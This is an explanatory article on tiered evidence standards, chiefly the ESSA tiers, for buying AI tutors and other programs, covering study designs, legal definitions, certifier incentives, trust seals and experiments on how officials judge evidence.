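# Tiered evidence standards for buying AI in schools, hospitals and government

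## The four tiers and the people who rely on them

Tiered evidence standards sort the research behind a product into ranked levels, so that people who cannot judge the research themselves can at least see what kind it is. The best-known set in American education comes from the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 (ESSA), the main federal law on schools. Its four levels, which educators usually number Tier 1 to Tier 4, are strong evidence, moderate evidence, promising evidence, and "demonstrates a rationale". Congress wrote them for all kinds of school programs, and sellers of educational software, including AI, have adopted the labels.

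Most of the people who rely on the labels are not researchers. For example, an official who buys software for a mid-sized school district may have a budget, a deadline and a folder of documents from the vendor, but no training in statistics. If the vendor says that its AI reading tutor is "evidence-based" and safe for children, both claims may well be true, but the official cannot check either. The two claims also need different checks, because the first means that children will read better on average and the second means that no child, or almost none, will come to harm.

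### How researchers estimate an effect

Students who use a product would have learned something without it. In a presentation on the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC), the US Education Department's reviewer of education research, Pollard (2022) gave the example of the claim "Improved reading scores by 30 points!" beside a chart of scores at the beginning and end of a year. Reading scores tend to rise over a school year whatever software a school buys, so the 30 points mean little until someone works out how much the same children would have improved without the product. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it from other children, and the main study designs differ in how they choose those children.

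In a randomized trial, researchers use a lottery to choose which students, classes or schools get the product. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average, even in ways the researchers never measured, so a later difference is good evidence that the product caused it. In a quasi-experiment, researchers work without a lottery and compare users with similar non-users, such as students with the same scores last year in schools that did not buy the product. This balances the groups on the traits used for matching, but possibly on nothing else. A correlational study relates use of the product to results, adjusting statistically for differences such as earlier scores or family income. Its great weakness is selection bias: students who choose to use a program may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their scores.

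Researchers usually report the result as an effect size. Suppose the students with the tutor score an average of 8 points higher than the comparison group on a test whose scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 40 points. The effect size is 8/40, or 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

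By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if one at least that large would turn up less than 5 percent of the time when the product did nothing. The threshold depends heavily on how many students took part. With $n$ students in each of two groups, a lottery among individual students and no adjustment for earlier scores, chance alone shifts the effect size by roughly $\sqrt{2/n}$, and a significant result has to be about twice that. The threshold is about 0.21 with 175 students in each group and about 0.04 with 5,000, an effect too small for any teacher to notice. Adjusting for earlier scores lowers the threshold, and holding the lottery among whole schools raises it. So a significant effect may not be large, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

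### What the law requires

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* sets out the tiers under the term "evidence-based", at 20 U.S.C. 7801(21). For the top three tiers, a program must show a statistically significant effect on improving student outcomes "or other relevant outcomes", and the tier depends on the study's design. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions that apply to all Department programs*, at 34 CFR 77.1, adds detail for the Department's competitive grants. The table compares the statute's test with the regulation's test for a single study.

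| Tier | Statute | Regulation, for competitive grants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong | At least one well-designed, well-implemented experimental study | Meets WWC standards without reservations; at least 350 students at more than one site; sample overlaps with the populations and settings to be served; no overriding negative effects |
| 2. Moderate | At least one such quasi-experimental study | Meets WWC standards with or without reservations; same size rule; overlap with the populations or the settings; no overriding negative effects |
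| 3. Promising | At least one such correlational study, with statistical controls for selection bias | No minimum size and no overlap rule; no overriding negative effects |
| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | High-quality research or a positive evaluation suggests that the program is likely to work, and efforts to examine its effects are under way | A logic model, with citations to high-quality research suggesting a significant improvement is likely |

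A logic model is a diagram or description of how the parts of a program should lead to the intended results. The regulation's version of Tier 4 requires a logic model but leaves out the statute's second condition, the continuing study.

One positive study is enough for any of the top three tiers. Under the statute's definition, a program keeps its tier even if five other studies of it found no benefit. The U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) advises schools to consider what most studies of a program find, but that guidance is not binding.

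The definition applies only where another provision of the law uses the term, and for most purposes all four tiers count. However, school-improvement money under section 6303 of title 20 can pay only for interventions in the top three. According to GAO's *K-12 Education* (2024), a report by the audit office of Congress, states must generally set aside at least 7 percent of their Title I funds (federal aid for schools with many low-income children) for school improvement. The schools identified for improvement include the lowest-performing 5 percent of Title I schools in each state. When the law was new, Education Week (2016) reported that very few school-improvement models had met the top standard. If a district buys an AI tutor with its own money, this definition does not require the product to meet any tier.

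The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which became law in January 2002, directed federal money toward programs that rested on "scientifically based research". It defined such research by its systematic methods, rigorous analysis, review by independent experts and preference for random assignment. The definition did not sort evidence into tiers or require that anyone had found the program to work. In 2015, ESSA replaced it with four tiers, the top three of which require a measured benefit.

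The Department's 2023 guidance says the regulation goes further than the statute because officials with limited grant money have to rank applicants. The guidance calls the stricter criteria optional for everyone else. "Tier 1" can therefore mean two things. A randomized trial of 90 students in a single school, with one significant gain, fits the statute's wording but on its own would fail several of the regulation's requirements. A vendor can truthfully put "ESSA Tier 1" on a brochure in the looser sense, and the official reading it has no way to tell which sense is meant.

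The stricter sense may not last. The U.S. Department of Education's *Education Department General Administrative Regulations* (2026), a rule proposed on August 24, 2026, would cut the top three definitions back to roughly the statute's wording, with no 350-student minimum and no reference to the WWC. Outside organizations could verify strong or moderate evidence if they showed the Department that their process was rigorous and public. The Department planned to finish the rule in late 2026. Langeveld (2026), in *NCME Joins Friends of IES Coalition in Comments Urging Withdrawal*, reported that 34 scientific and professional organizations had asked the Department to withdraw the changes. If the rule went ahead, the organizations wanted it to keep regression discontinuity designs, which compare students just above a cutoff score with students just below it. The current regulation counts these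 as experimental studies, but the proposal leaves them out of its lists of experimental and quasi-experimental designs.

### From a study to a rating

The statute does not define "well-designed and well-implemented," and an official without research training cannot supply a definition. Reviewers at a clearinghouse therefore judge studies against fixed standards and publish the results. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Procedures Handbook* divides this process into five steps.

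First the reviewers write a protocol that fixes which programs, students and outcomes they will consider. They then search for the relevant literature and screen out studies that do not fit, such as those with no comparison group. Most of the judgment comes in the fourth step, the review of each remaining study. In a randomized trial the main worry is attrition, the loss of students between the lottery and the final test. If many leave, and especially if more leave one group than the other, the lottery no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. For those trials, and for all quasi-experiments, the reviewers look at baseline equivalence, meaning whether the two groups had similar scores and backgrounds at the start. In the last step they publish the findings with a rating: the study meets the standards without reservations, meets them with reservations, or does not meet them. (Since November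 2025, under the What Works Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025), a pilot version of the process has used AI tools such as large language models.)

The review can move a program down a tier. Under the American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Criteria* (2019), a trial with high attrition supports only Tier 2, and a quasi-experiment without demonstrated baseline equivalence supports only Tier 3. Even a careful quasi-experiment cannot qualify a program for the top tier.

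The WWC also combines studies in intervention reports, which cover particular programs, and practice guides, which recommend ways of teaching. Either can support a tier under the regulation. An intervention report that finds a "positive effect" can support moderate evidence with as few as 20 students, if they come from more than one site. When a practice guide recommends a method of teaching phonics, for example, the evidence is about the method, and nobody needs to have tested the software a vendor built around it.

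Buyers see three kinds of label that are easy to confuse. A clearinghouse rating is a reviewer's verdict on one or more studies. An ESSA tier is a legal category for the evidence behind a program. The statute names no office that awards tiers, so a state, a district or a vendor can each assert that a program meets one. A badge is a mark that a vendor may display after a certifier judges that its product meets the certifier's standard. That standard may be one of the ESSA tiers, including the lowest, or something else, such as a standard for privacy or ease of use. Officials can therefore learn very little from a badge until they know which standard the certifier applied and what documents it saw.

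### One reading tutor at four stages

Suppose a company builds an AI tutor that listens to second-graders read aloud, corrects their mistakes and picks the next story. This example and all its figures are invented.

At first the company has only a logic model, in which more practice with immediate correction should lead to more fluent reading, and more fluent reading to better understanding. It cites sound research in which children read better after an adult listened and corrected them. The tutor meets the statute's test for Tier 4 once somebody begins a study of its effects. The official now knows that the idea is reasonable, but not whether software that listens and corrects helps children as an adult does. A pilot may not settle that either. *Tier 4*, a U.S. Department of Education handout on educational technology, describes an imaginary district that tries a science app with 100 students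 in four classrooms for eight weeks. The students' results improve between the first test and the last, but the app still has only a rationale behind it because the district has no non-users to compare them with.

Next, the company analyzes a year of usage records for 2,000 students. Those who read with the tutor for at least half an hour a week finish 0.25 standard deviations ahead of those who rarely opened it, after adjustment for last year's scores and family income. The difference is statistically significant, so the study counts as Tier 3 evidence. The U.S. Department of Education's *Tier 3* describes a similar study of the science app, in which students choose whether to use it and researchers control for demographics and school characteristics. The administrators want Tier 2 or Tier 1 evidence before they pay for the app across the district, and they are right to hesitate. Children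 who like reading, for example, will log more minutes with a reading tutor, and a teacher who keeps a class to its weekly half hour is probably good at other things too. Adjusting for last year's scores removes some of this bias, but nobody can say how much.

A university team then compares 1,500 students in 20 schools that bought the tutor with 1,500 students in 20 schools that did not, matched on earlier scores. This time the team counts every student in the buying schools, including those who never logged in, so keen readers no longer distort the result. The effect is 0.12 and statistically significant, and the tutor qualifies for Tier 2. But the schools may still differ in other ways. For example, a principal who bought the tutor may also have hired a reading coach that year.

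Finally, the team uses a lottery to give the tutor to half of 800 students in eight schools. Few drop out. The effect is 0.10, again significant, and enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The study meets the statute's definition of Tier 1, and also the regulation's if it passes review and its students and schools resemble the buyer's. The official now has good reason to think that the tutor raised scores in those eight schools, but still doesn't know whether it would do so for older children or children still learning English, or whether four percentile points are worth the price. The company may also have replaced the language model inside the tutor since the trial ended, and neither definition has a rule about versions.

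If the trial had found no difference, the tutor would not have reached Tier 1, but it would have kept Tier 2, because the matched comparison would still be one positive study. The regulation disqualifies a program only for an overriding, statistically significant negative effect, so finding no effect in the best study of the tutor would not have changed its label.

### Efficacy claims and safety claims

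The evidence tiers the AI tutor reached all concern efficacy, the claim that a product improves some outcome, usually on average. A safety claim is that the product will not cause a stated harm, or will cause it only rarely. An AI tutor might leak children's voice recordings, give a dangerous answer to a child in distress, or use a speech recognizer that keeps marking a child with a strong accent as wrong when the child has read the sentence correctly.

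The ESSA tiers do not grade such claims, because the statute's test is about improvement. The regulation also counts negative effects, but only on "relevant outcomes", which it defines as those the program is designed to improve. A tutor that lowered reading scores could therefore fail the test, but one that leaked the recordings would still pass if it raised reading scores.

A good efficacy trial does not establish that a product is safe. A tutor can produce an average gain of 0.10 and still seriously harm a few children, and a trial in which 400 children use it can easily miss a harm that affects one child in several thousand. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand which harms to look for, and the vendor, who says only that the tutor is "safe", names none. In the Department's science-app example, the district makes sure that its use of the app will comply with student privacy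 law as a separate task, before it draws up the logic model, and no tier of evidence would have answered that question.

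## What a tier can tell a buyer in theory

The vendor of an AI tutor usually knows more about it than the district that might buy it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how badly this can damage a market. Suppose the quality of the cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot see quality, so all the cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5, and buyers value them at 0.75. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars won't sell either. Whatever the price, buyers value the cars on offer at only three quarters of it, so nobody trades.

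A software company has no use for an unsold license, so buyers' distrust can lead it to spend less on quality rather than withhold its product. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply Akerlof's argument to AI. If buyers discount every vendor's claims equally, a firm that pays for safety teams and testing cannot charge more for the result. The researchers advocate independent certification, but the reasoning holds whether or not certification would solve the problem.

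Akerlof named several institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licenses. An evidence tier is most like a license, except that a school can usually buy products that have no tier.

### When a label separates good products from bad

A label is informative only if good sellers find it easier to get than bad ones do. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), the sellers are workers, worth either 1 or 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. Education does not make them more productive, and reaching level $y$ costs the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a level $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else, so reaching $y^*$ raises a worker's pay by 1. If $y^*$ is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find it worthwhile, so the employer can tell exactly who they are. If $y^*$ is below 1, everybody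 gets the education, and if it is above 2, nobody does.

Tier 4 mostly asks for a written rationale, which gives a buyer little evidence that a product works. A competent writer can produce a logic model for a useless tutor as quickly as for a good one, and cite the same research. The statute also requires a study to be under way, which is more expensive, but the vendor can use the label before anyone knows the results.

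A randomized trial costs the same whether or not the product works, but an effective product is more likely to succeed. At the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, a useless product has about a 2.5 percent chance of a significant positive result, because half of the false alarms suggest harm instead of benefit. Suppose an effective product has a 50 percent chance (the study's power) and each trial costs $500,000. On average, the vendor of the effective product will spend $1 million to get one success, while the vendor of the useless one will need 40 trials and spend $20 million.

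This gap shrinks in the middle tiers, where students are not randomly assigned and selection bias can affect the results. A larger sample makes a randomized trial more trustworthy, but in a biased comparison it mostly makes the bias statistically significant. Suppose the tutor is useless but keen readers choose it, and they finish 0.10 standard deviations ahead even after adjustment for earlier scores. With 175 students in each group, the tutor has about a 15 percent chance of a significant positive result. With 5,000 in each group, it is almost certain to get one.

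Requiring a trial may not deter a vendor whose product doesn't work if approval is worth enough. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug company that pays $10 million for a trial that useless drugs pass 5 percent of the time. If approval brings $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million and stays out. If approval brings $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and applies. If there were 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs passed 80 percent of the time, 56 percent of the approved drugs would be useless.

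*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) derives the matching rule for a regulator, which is that the chance of approving a useless product should equal the cost of the trial divided by the seller's benefit from approval. For an average late-stage drug trial, that chance is around 15 percent, looser than the usual threshold. A 2.5 percent chance of approval keeps useless products out as long as the label is worth less than 40 times the cost of the trial. That limit is $20 million for the $500,000 trial but only $2 million for a $50,000 trial in a couple of schools, and the statute sets no minimum trial size.

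*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) finds that a seller's costs discourage p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one comes out significant, only to the extent that data are expensive to collect. This deterrent may be weak for vendors of AI products. A company whose AI tutor logs every session already has the data and can run another analysis in an afternoon.

### What one positive study is worth

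The statute requires only one positive study, so a vendor can keep running studies until one is positive. If a useless product has a 2.5 percent chance of success in each study, its chance of at least one success in ten independent studies is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22 percent.

The buyer also needs to know how likely a product with a positive study is to work. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 products, 200 work and 800 do nothing, and each study has 50 percent power and a 2.5 percent false positive rate. If each vendor runs one study of its product, 100 of the working products and 20 of the useless ones get a positive result, so about 83 percent of the products with a positive study work. If each vendor runs five studies and shows the best, about 194 working products and 95 useless ones have a positive study, and the share that work falls to 67 percent.

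Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave the general formula, which can be written as

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{R(1-\beta^n)}{R(1-\beta^n) + 1 - (1-\alpha)^n}$$

PPV, the positive predictive value, is the chance that a product with at least one positive study works. $R$ is the ratio of working to useless products (here 0.25), $\beta$ is the chance that a study misses a real effect (0.5), $\alpha$ is the chance of a false positive (0.025), and $n$ is the number of studies. The value of $R$ assumes that 20 percent of products work, and PPV depends heavily on that assumption.

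| Share of products that work | One study | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| 20% | 83% | 67% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 89% | 82% |

The official sees the same brochure in every column, with one significant result on it.

These figures also assume that the studies are independent and unbiased, that each measures one outcome, and that a product either works or does nothing. Real studies often break these assumptions in the vendor's favor. A single trial that measures five unrelated skills gives a useless product the same 12 percent chance of a success as five separate trials (less if the skills are related). Suppose also that selective reporting or flexible analysis gives a positive result to one in ten of the studies that should not have had one. By another of Ioannidis's formulas, the 83 percent for a single study then drops to 53 percent, the same as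 if the vendor had shown only the best of ten studies. Studies that developers run or pay for tend to report larger effects than independent ones, and this kind of bias may be part of the reason.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected to Ioannidis's sweeping title. They found his argument partly circular, because his model weakens the evidence from every study so much that hardly any could be convincing. Their objection does not affect the table, which needs only the rules of probability, but it is a reason to treat the 53 percent for biased studies as an illustration. The formulas and the tiers also treat all significant results alike, though a result far beyond the threshold is better evidence than one that barely passes it.

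Requiring a second positive study would help a good deal. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that replication raises the chance that a finding is true. Among the 1,000 imaginary products, 99 percent of those with two positive studies out of two work. If vendors run five studies and show the best two, the figure is still 97 percent. However, if each product has only two studies, three quarters of the working products would fail this rule. The rule also gives buyers much less protection if both studies share the same bias.

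### Who sets the bar

A vendor that cannot or will not run trials may buy a badge from a certifier instead. The certifier then has a reason to please vendors rather than schools, because vendors are its customers. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) found that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, even if it knows much more.

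A certifier can earn more by telling buyers less. Suppose the values of AI tutors are spread evenly from \$0 to \$100 per student. Districts pay what they believe a tutor is worth, and they assume that one without a certificate is worth nothing. If the certifier publishes each tutor's exact value, no vendor will pay more for certification than its tutor is worth. The most profitable single fee is then \$50, which the better half of vendors will pay, so the certifier earns an average of \$25 per vendor. If it instead gives the same badge to every tutor worth more than nothing, districts learn almost nothing about a tutor's value and will pay the average of \$50 for any tutor with the badge. Every vendor will then pay nearly \$50 for the badge, so the certifier earns nearly twice as much as before.

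Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, are less hopeful that certifiers will reveal rejections. In their model of tiered certification, sellers often apply to the most demanding certifier first, hide the rejection if they fail, and then go to an easier one. Buyers who understand this grow suspicious of the lower tier, which gives other sellers more reason to try for the higher one. Certifiers keep rejections secret because sellers prefer it and can choose where to apply; who pays the fee matters less. Forcing certifiers to publish rejections does not always help buyers, since some sellers would then avoid the demanding certifier and buyers would learn less about them. Farhi and his co-authors add that the case for publishing is stronger if buyers are naive, as many non-expert buyers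 probably are.

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the arrangement can be changed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors whom the plants chose and paid systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. According to 3ie, an organization that supports impact evaluations, the trial covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other agencies recheck some of the reports. These auditors reported more truthfully. Since the reform changed several things at once, a state education department cannot learn from the result whether assigning certifiers to vendors would be enough or whether it would also have to pay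 them.

### The trust seals

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) is the best test of these ideas on a commercial badge. It studied the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones do or, equivalently, if certified sites are trustworthy more often than uncertified ones.

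To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems entered a new email address in each web form they found and counted the junk mail each address received. They also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. The sample was about half a million of the most popular sites. Of the 924 with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without the seal.

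The difference remained when Edelman adjusted for traffic and type of site. Certified sites tend to be complicated, which might explain the difference, because a complicated site can fail in more ways. Edelman therefore compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and the certified ones still did significantly worse, though by a smaller margin.

A rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, did better, with only 3 of 287 certified sites found untrustworthy. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. But with so few untrustworthy sites, BBBOnLine's advantage over uncertified sites was not statistically significant. The program also stayed small. It had issued 631 certificates and had a backlog, and it later closed to new applicants.

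Edelman's evidence has two weaknesses. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor penalized sites for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict. Some of the 50 sites may therefore have kept every promise the seal covered. But a visitor who took the seal to mean that a site was safe would still have been misled, and an official can misread an education badge in the same way. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that on average 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both statements were true, certified sites could still be worse than the rest if bad sites were more likely to apply.

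Edelman suggested that visitors kept trusting such a seal, and sites kept paying for it, because some users are naive and others learn slowly, so bad companies that join later benefit from the reputation of the good ones that joined early. The membership lists fit this account. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behavior.

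### The case for a low tier

Tier 4 may still be worth having. To write a proper logic model, a vendor has to replace a claim too vague to be proved wrong, such as "our tutor supports literacy", with one a district can check, such as "half an hour a week will make second-graders read aloud more fluently by spring". If the vendor names the outcome before the study, it also can't measure five skills and advertise only the best result.

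A low evidence requirement also brings in more sellers. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler found that a regulator who wants buyers to have as much information as possible may prefer a less precise certificate, because more sellers will take it up. A new product cannot have a finished trial, and if buyers required one, many good products would never reach the students needed to run it.

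The danger is that vendors stop at the lowest tier. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) worked out how much a buyer can reward rising levels of evidence before useless products become profitable. They use a running score of the evidence, which has at most a $1/a$ chance of ever reaching level $a$ if the product is useless. A payment of $r$ at that level therefore costs the buyer at most $r/a$ on average for a useless product. If these average costs add up to no more than the vendor's entry cost, the vendor of a useless product cannot expect a profit, whenever it decides to stop. With an entry cost of $500,000, for example, a buyer could promise $1 million at level 5 and another $6 million at level 20, because $1/5 + 6/20 = 0.5$ in millions of dollars.

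Every product starts at level 1, so a payment there counts in full. Tier 4 is in much the same position if any vendor can write a rationale, so the label should bring in no more business than it cost to earn. But all four tiers count for most purposes under ESSA, so a vendor with a good rationale may gain little from paying for a trial.

Whether it does gain depends on how buyers treat the labels, which the economists had to make assumptions about. In Spence's model, employers hire people, see how productive they are and correct any mistaken beliefs about education. A district that buys a tutor sees its students' scores but not what they would have scored without it, so it could misread a label for years without finding out. The models also mostly assume that sellers know how good their products are. A start-up may sincerely believe in a tutor that does nothing, and its decision whether to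 run an honest trial may be unrelated to the odds of passing. Theory alone can't establish how common such vendors are, or whether an official who sees "Tier 3" on a brochure takes it as a warning or a recommendation.

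## Experiments on how officials weigh evidence

A tier mostly summarizes how researchers designed a study, so it can help buyers only if they care about design or will trust a label based on it. Since 2018 several teams have tested this on working officials, usually with a conjoint experiment. Officials choose between two imaginary studies or programs described by the same list of features, and a computer sets the value of each feature at random. If officials pick a program 55 percent of the time when a randomized trial supports it and 45 percent of the time when only a correlational study does, the randomized trial raises the program's chance of being picked by 10 percentage points. Because every feature varies independently, researchers can also distinguish a preference for randomized trials from a preference for large samples.

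### Choosing between studies

*Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,079 people in American state and district education offices. They had signed up for online training from a nonprofit organization, and 81 percent of those invited completed both surveys. Each person made five choices between two studies of charter schools (publicly funded schools that run themselves), imagining a policy decision in their own district or state. They saw each study's size, the number of sites, the students' poverty and race, the type of area and how the researchers had compared students. They did not see the results, so they couldn't choose a study because they agreed with its findings.

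The officials were 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study with 2,000 students than one with 500, and 14.0 points more likely to choose one with ten sites than one with a single site. They also preferred studies from places like their own. Each percentage point of difference in the share of poor students lowered a study's chance of being chosen by about 0.3 points, and a match in the type of area (urban, suburban or rural) raised it by 7.9 points. But about five years after ESSA's tiers became law, using a lottery gave a study only a small advantage, which was not statistically significant.

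About three quarters of these officials correctly answered a quiz question about random assignment, and the average score on the whole quiz was between 7 and 8 out of 11. Each additional correct answer made an official 1.3 points more likely to choose the lottery study. Nakajima suggests that officials may know phrases such as "randomized control trial" from ESSA without understanding why the method matters. The survey described the study only as a comparison of students who won a charter school place in a lottery with students who lost. Officials had to work out for themselves that this comparison avoids selection bias, which they would not have had to do if the study had been labeled with a tier.

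How much should design have mattered? A standard model of learning, which Nakajima used in a second experiment, gives a rough answer. An official starts with a guess about a product's effect, reads a study and moves part of the way toward its result. The share of the way is

$$\pi = \frac{v_{\text{prior}}}{v_{\text{prior}} + v_{\text{study}}}$$

where $v_{\text{prior}}$ is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the official's first guess, and $v_{\text{study}}$ is the variance of the study's error. Suppose the official's guess could easily be off by 0.10, so that $v_{\text{prior}}$ is 0.01. A randomized trial with 5,000 students in each group has an error variance of 2/5,000, or 0.0004, and the official should move 96 percent of the way to its result. If selection bias could easily throw off a correlational study of the same size by another 0.10, the official should move only 49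 percent of the way. That is about what a randomized trial with 175 students in each group deserves (47 percent). On these invented but not outlandish numbers, 10,000 students in a correlational study are worth about as much as 350 in a randomized trial.

By the same reasoning, the officials were right to prefer studies done at many sites and in familiar settings, since a program may work in one place and not in another. Their only mistake was giving study design almost no weight in comparison.

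### Choosing between programs

A district buying an AI tutor chooses between products rather than studies, and the vendor shows it the results. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos studied a choice more like this one in *What policymakers want* (2026). In November 2025 they emailed 227,721 employees of American cities and counties, and 1,713 took part. Each participant compared four pairs of programs meant to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, and said which program in each pair, if either, they would recommend. The descriptions covered 15 features, including the size of the effect and how the evaluators had measured it.

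| Comparison | Increase in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect rather than none | 28 |
| Favorable rather than unfavorable politics | 8.9 |
| Low rather than high cost | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes rather than needing new ones | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant rather than insignificant result | 4.2 |
| About 5,000 participants rather than 20 | 3.2 |
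| Randomized experiment rather than focus group | 2.2 (not significant) |

A large effect reported from a focus group increased officials' support for a program about as much as one from a randomized experiment, even though a focus group has no comparison group and so can hardly measure an effect.

Officials also thought better of the research itself when it found large effects. With everything else held constant, they rated programs with large effects 0.33 standard deviations higher on internal validity (how well a study supports the claim that the program caused the result) than programs with no effect. They also thought the results would apply more widely. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect.

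This habit leads to poor choices because weak studies often report the largest effects. With 50 students in each group, an estimated effect has to reach about 0.40 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If an AI tutor's true effect is 0.10, any significant gain in a trial that small is overstated by a factor of about four or more. A trial with 5,000 students in each group would usually report something close to 0.10. An official who goes by effect size will choose the tutor with the small trial, and may also think it has the better research. Developers' own studies would get the same undeserved advantage because they typically report larger effects.

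The vendor can also choose how to express the effect. In the eviction scenario, a drop in the rate from 6 percent to 4.5 percent could be described as a drop of 0.5 standard deviations, 1.5 percentage points or 25 percent. Officials were more than 10 points more likely to recommend programs with large effects when they read a percentage change than with either of the other two measures.

Sample size mattered far less to these officials than to the officials Nakajima studied. Perhaps they paid less attention to it once they could see the results. The longer list of features is a less likely reason, because in pilots Spohn and colleagues found no systematic difference between tables with fewer than 10 features and tables with more than 20.

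Only 0.7 percent of the people the researchers emailed responded, and none of the programs concerned education. Nearly two fifths of the respondents were frontline staff, who may never choose a program at work. People who answer researchers' emails are probably more interested in research than most, which would make their indifference to study design more striking, but they may also have hurried through the tables. The best reason to believe the result on study design is that Nakajima, with a far higher response rate, found much the same among education officials.

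An experiment with people who had a professional interest in evaluation was less clear. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, surveyed 172 officials and aid workers, most of them at workshops on impact evaluation. They chose between programs to raise school enrollment. The officials would accept a program with an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. That is a high price, since the median effect of 36 cash-transfer programs on enrollment was 5.1 points. They would give up 6.4 points for an evaluation from their own country instead of another region. (In a later version of the paper, Vivalt and colleagues put the two figures at 5.0 and 5.8.)

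Officials' estimated preference for a randomized trial over an observational study was 3.8 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Aid workers' preference was 5.8 points, which was statistically significant. The experiment included only 431 choices by officials, so it could easily have missed a real preference for trials.

*Does Evidence Affect Policy Making?* (Igei, Umetani and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar program in a neighboring municipality also influenced Japanese local officials' choices, about as much as the opinions of mayors, supervisors and stakeholders did. Evidence that a program worked made officials modestly more likely to choose it, but evidence that it had no effect deterred them much more, and had the strongest negative influence of any kind of evidence. A program's ESSA tier does not reflect findings of no effect once the program has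 a positive study, so an official who sees only the tier will not learn of them.

### Officials who discounted weak evidence

Some experiments have found officials more discerning. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians treated correlational evidence as less informative, and they discounted imprecise estimates and convenience samples (people who were easy to reach rather than representative). But most of them still treated unreliable evidence as informative.

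*Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, a Good Authority article by Daniel Bergan and three other political communication researchers, describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. The officials read strong or weak evidence about policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence raised their support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. The strong evidence was several studies with large samples, and the weak evidence was one small study or an anecdote, so officials who cared only about the amount of evidence, not study design, could have responded the same way.

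The results of these experiments may differ partly because they asked different questions. A politician who has to judge how informative a study is will look for flaws in it. An official who has to recommend a program, as a school district does when it chooses an AI tutor, has to think about costs, politics and the promised effect, and can easily overlook the study's design.

### Changing officials' minds

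In Nakajima's second experiment, the same education officials predicted how much charter schools would raise math scores in an unnamed city modeled on Boston. On average, they predicted 0.03 standard deviations. Nakajima then randomly divided them into four groups. The first received no information, and the second learned that other officials had predicted 0.04. The third learned that researchers expected 0.25, and the fourth read the same figure with a short explanation of how school lotteries had made the estimate possible.

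The explanation made little difference at first. Officials who saw only the researchers' figure moved 35.5 percent of the way toward it, and those who also read the explanation moved 34.3 percent. Six weeks later, they were 7.2 percent of the way there without the explanation and 20.2 percent with it. An official who started at 0.03 would have moved to about 0.11 in either group, then fallen back to about 0.05 without the explanation or 0.07 with it.

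That is encouraging for anyone writing a guide to evidence for school officials, but the explanation always described a strong study design. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation helps a result influence officials' beliefs, but not whether it helps them tell good studies from bad. When Nakajima asked the officials to rank priorities for their own education agencies, those who had read the explanation also did not rank charter schools significantly higher than the others did.

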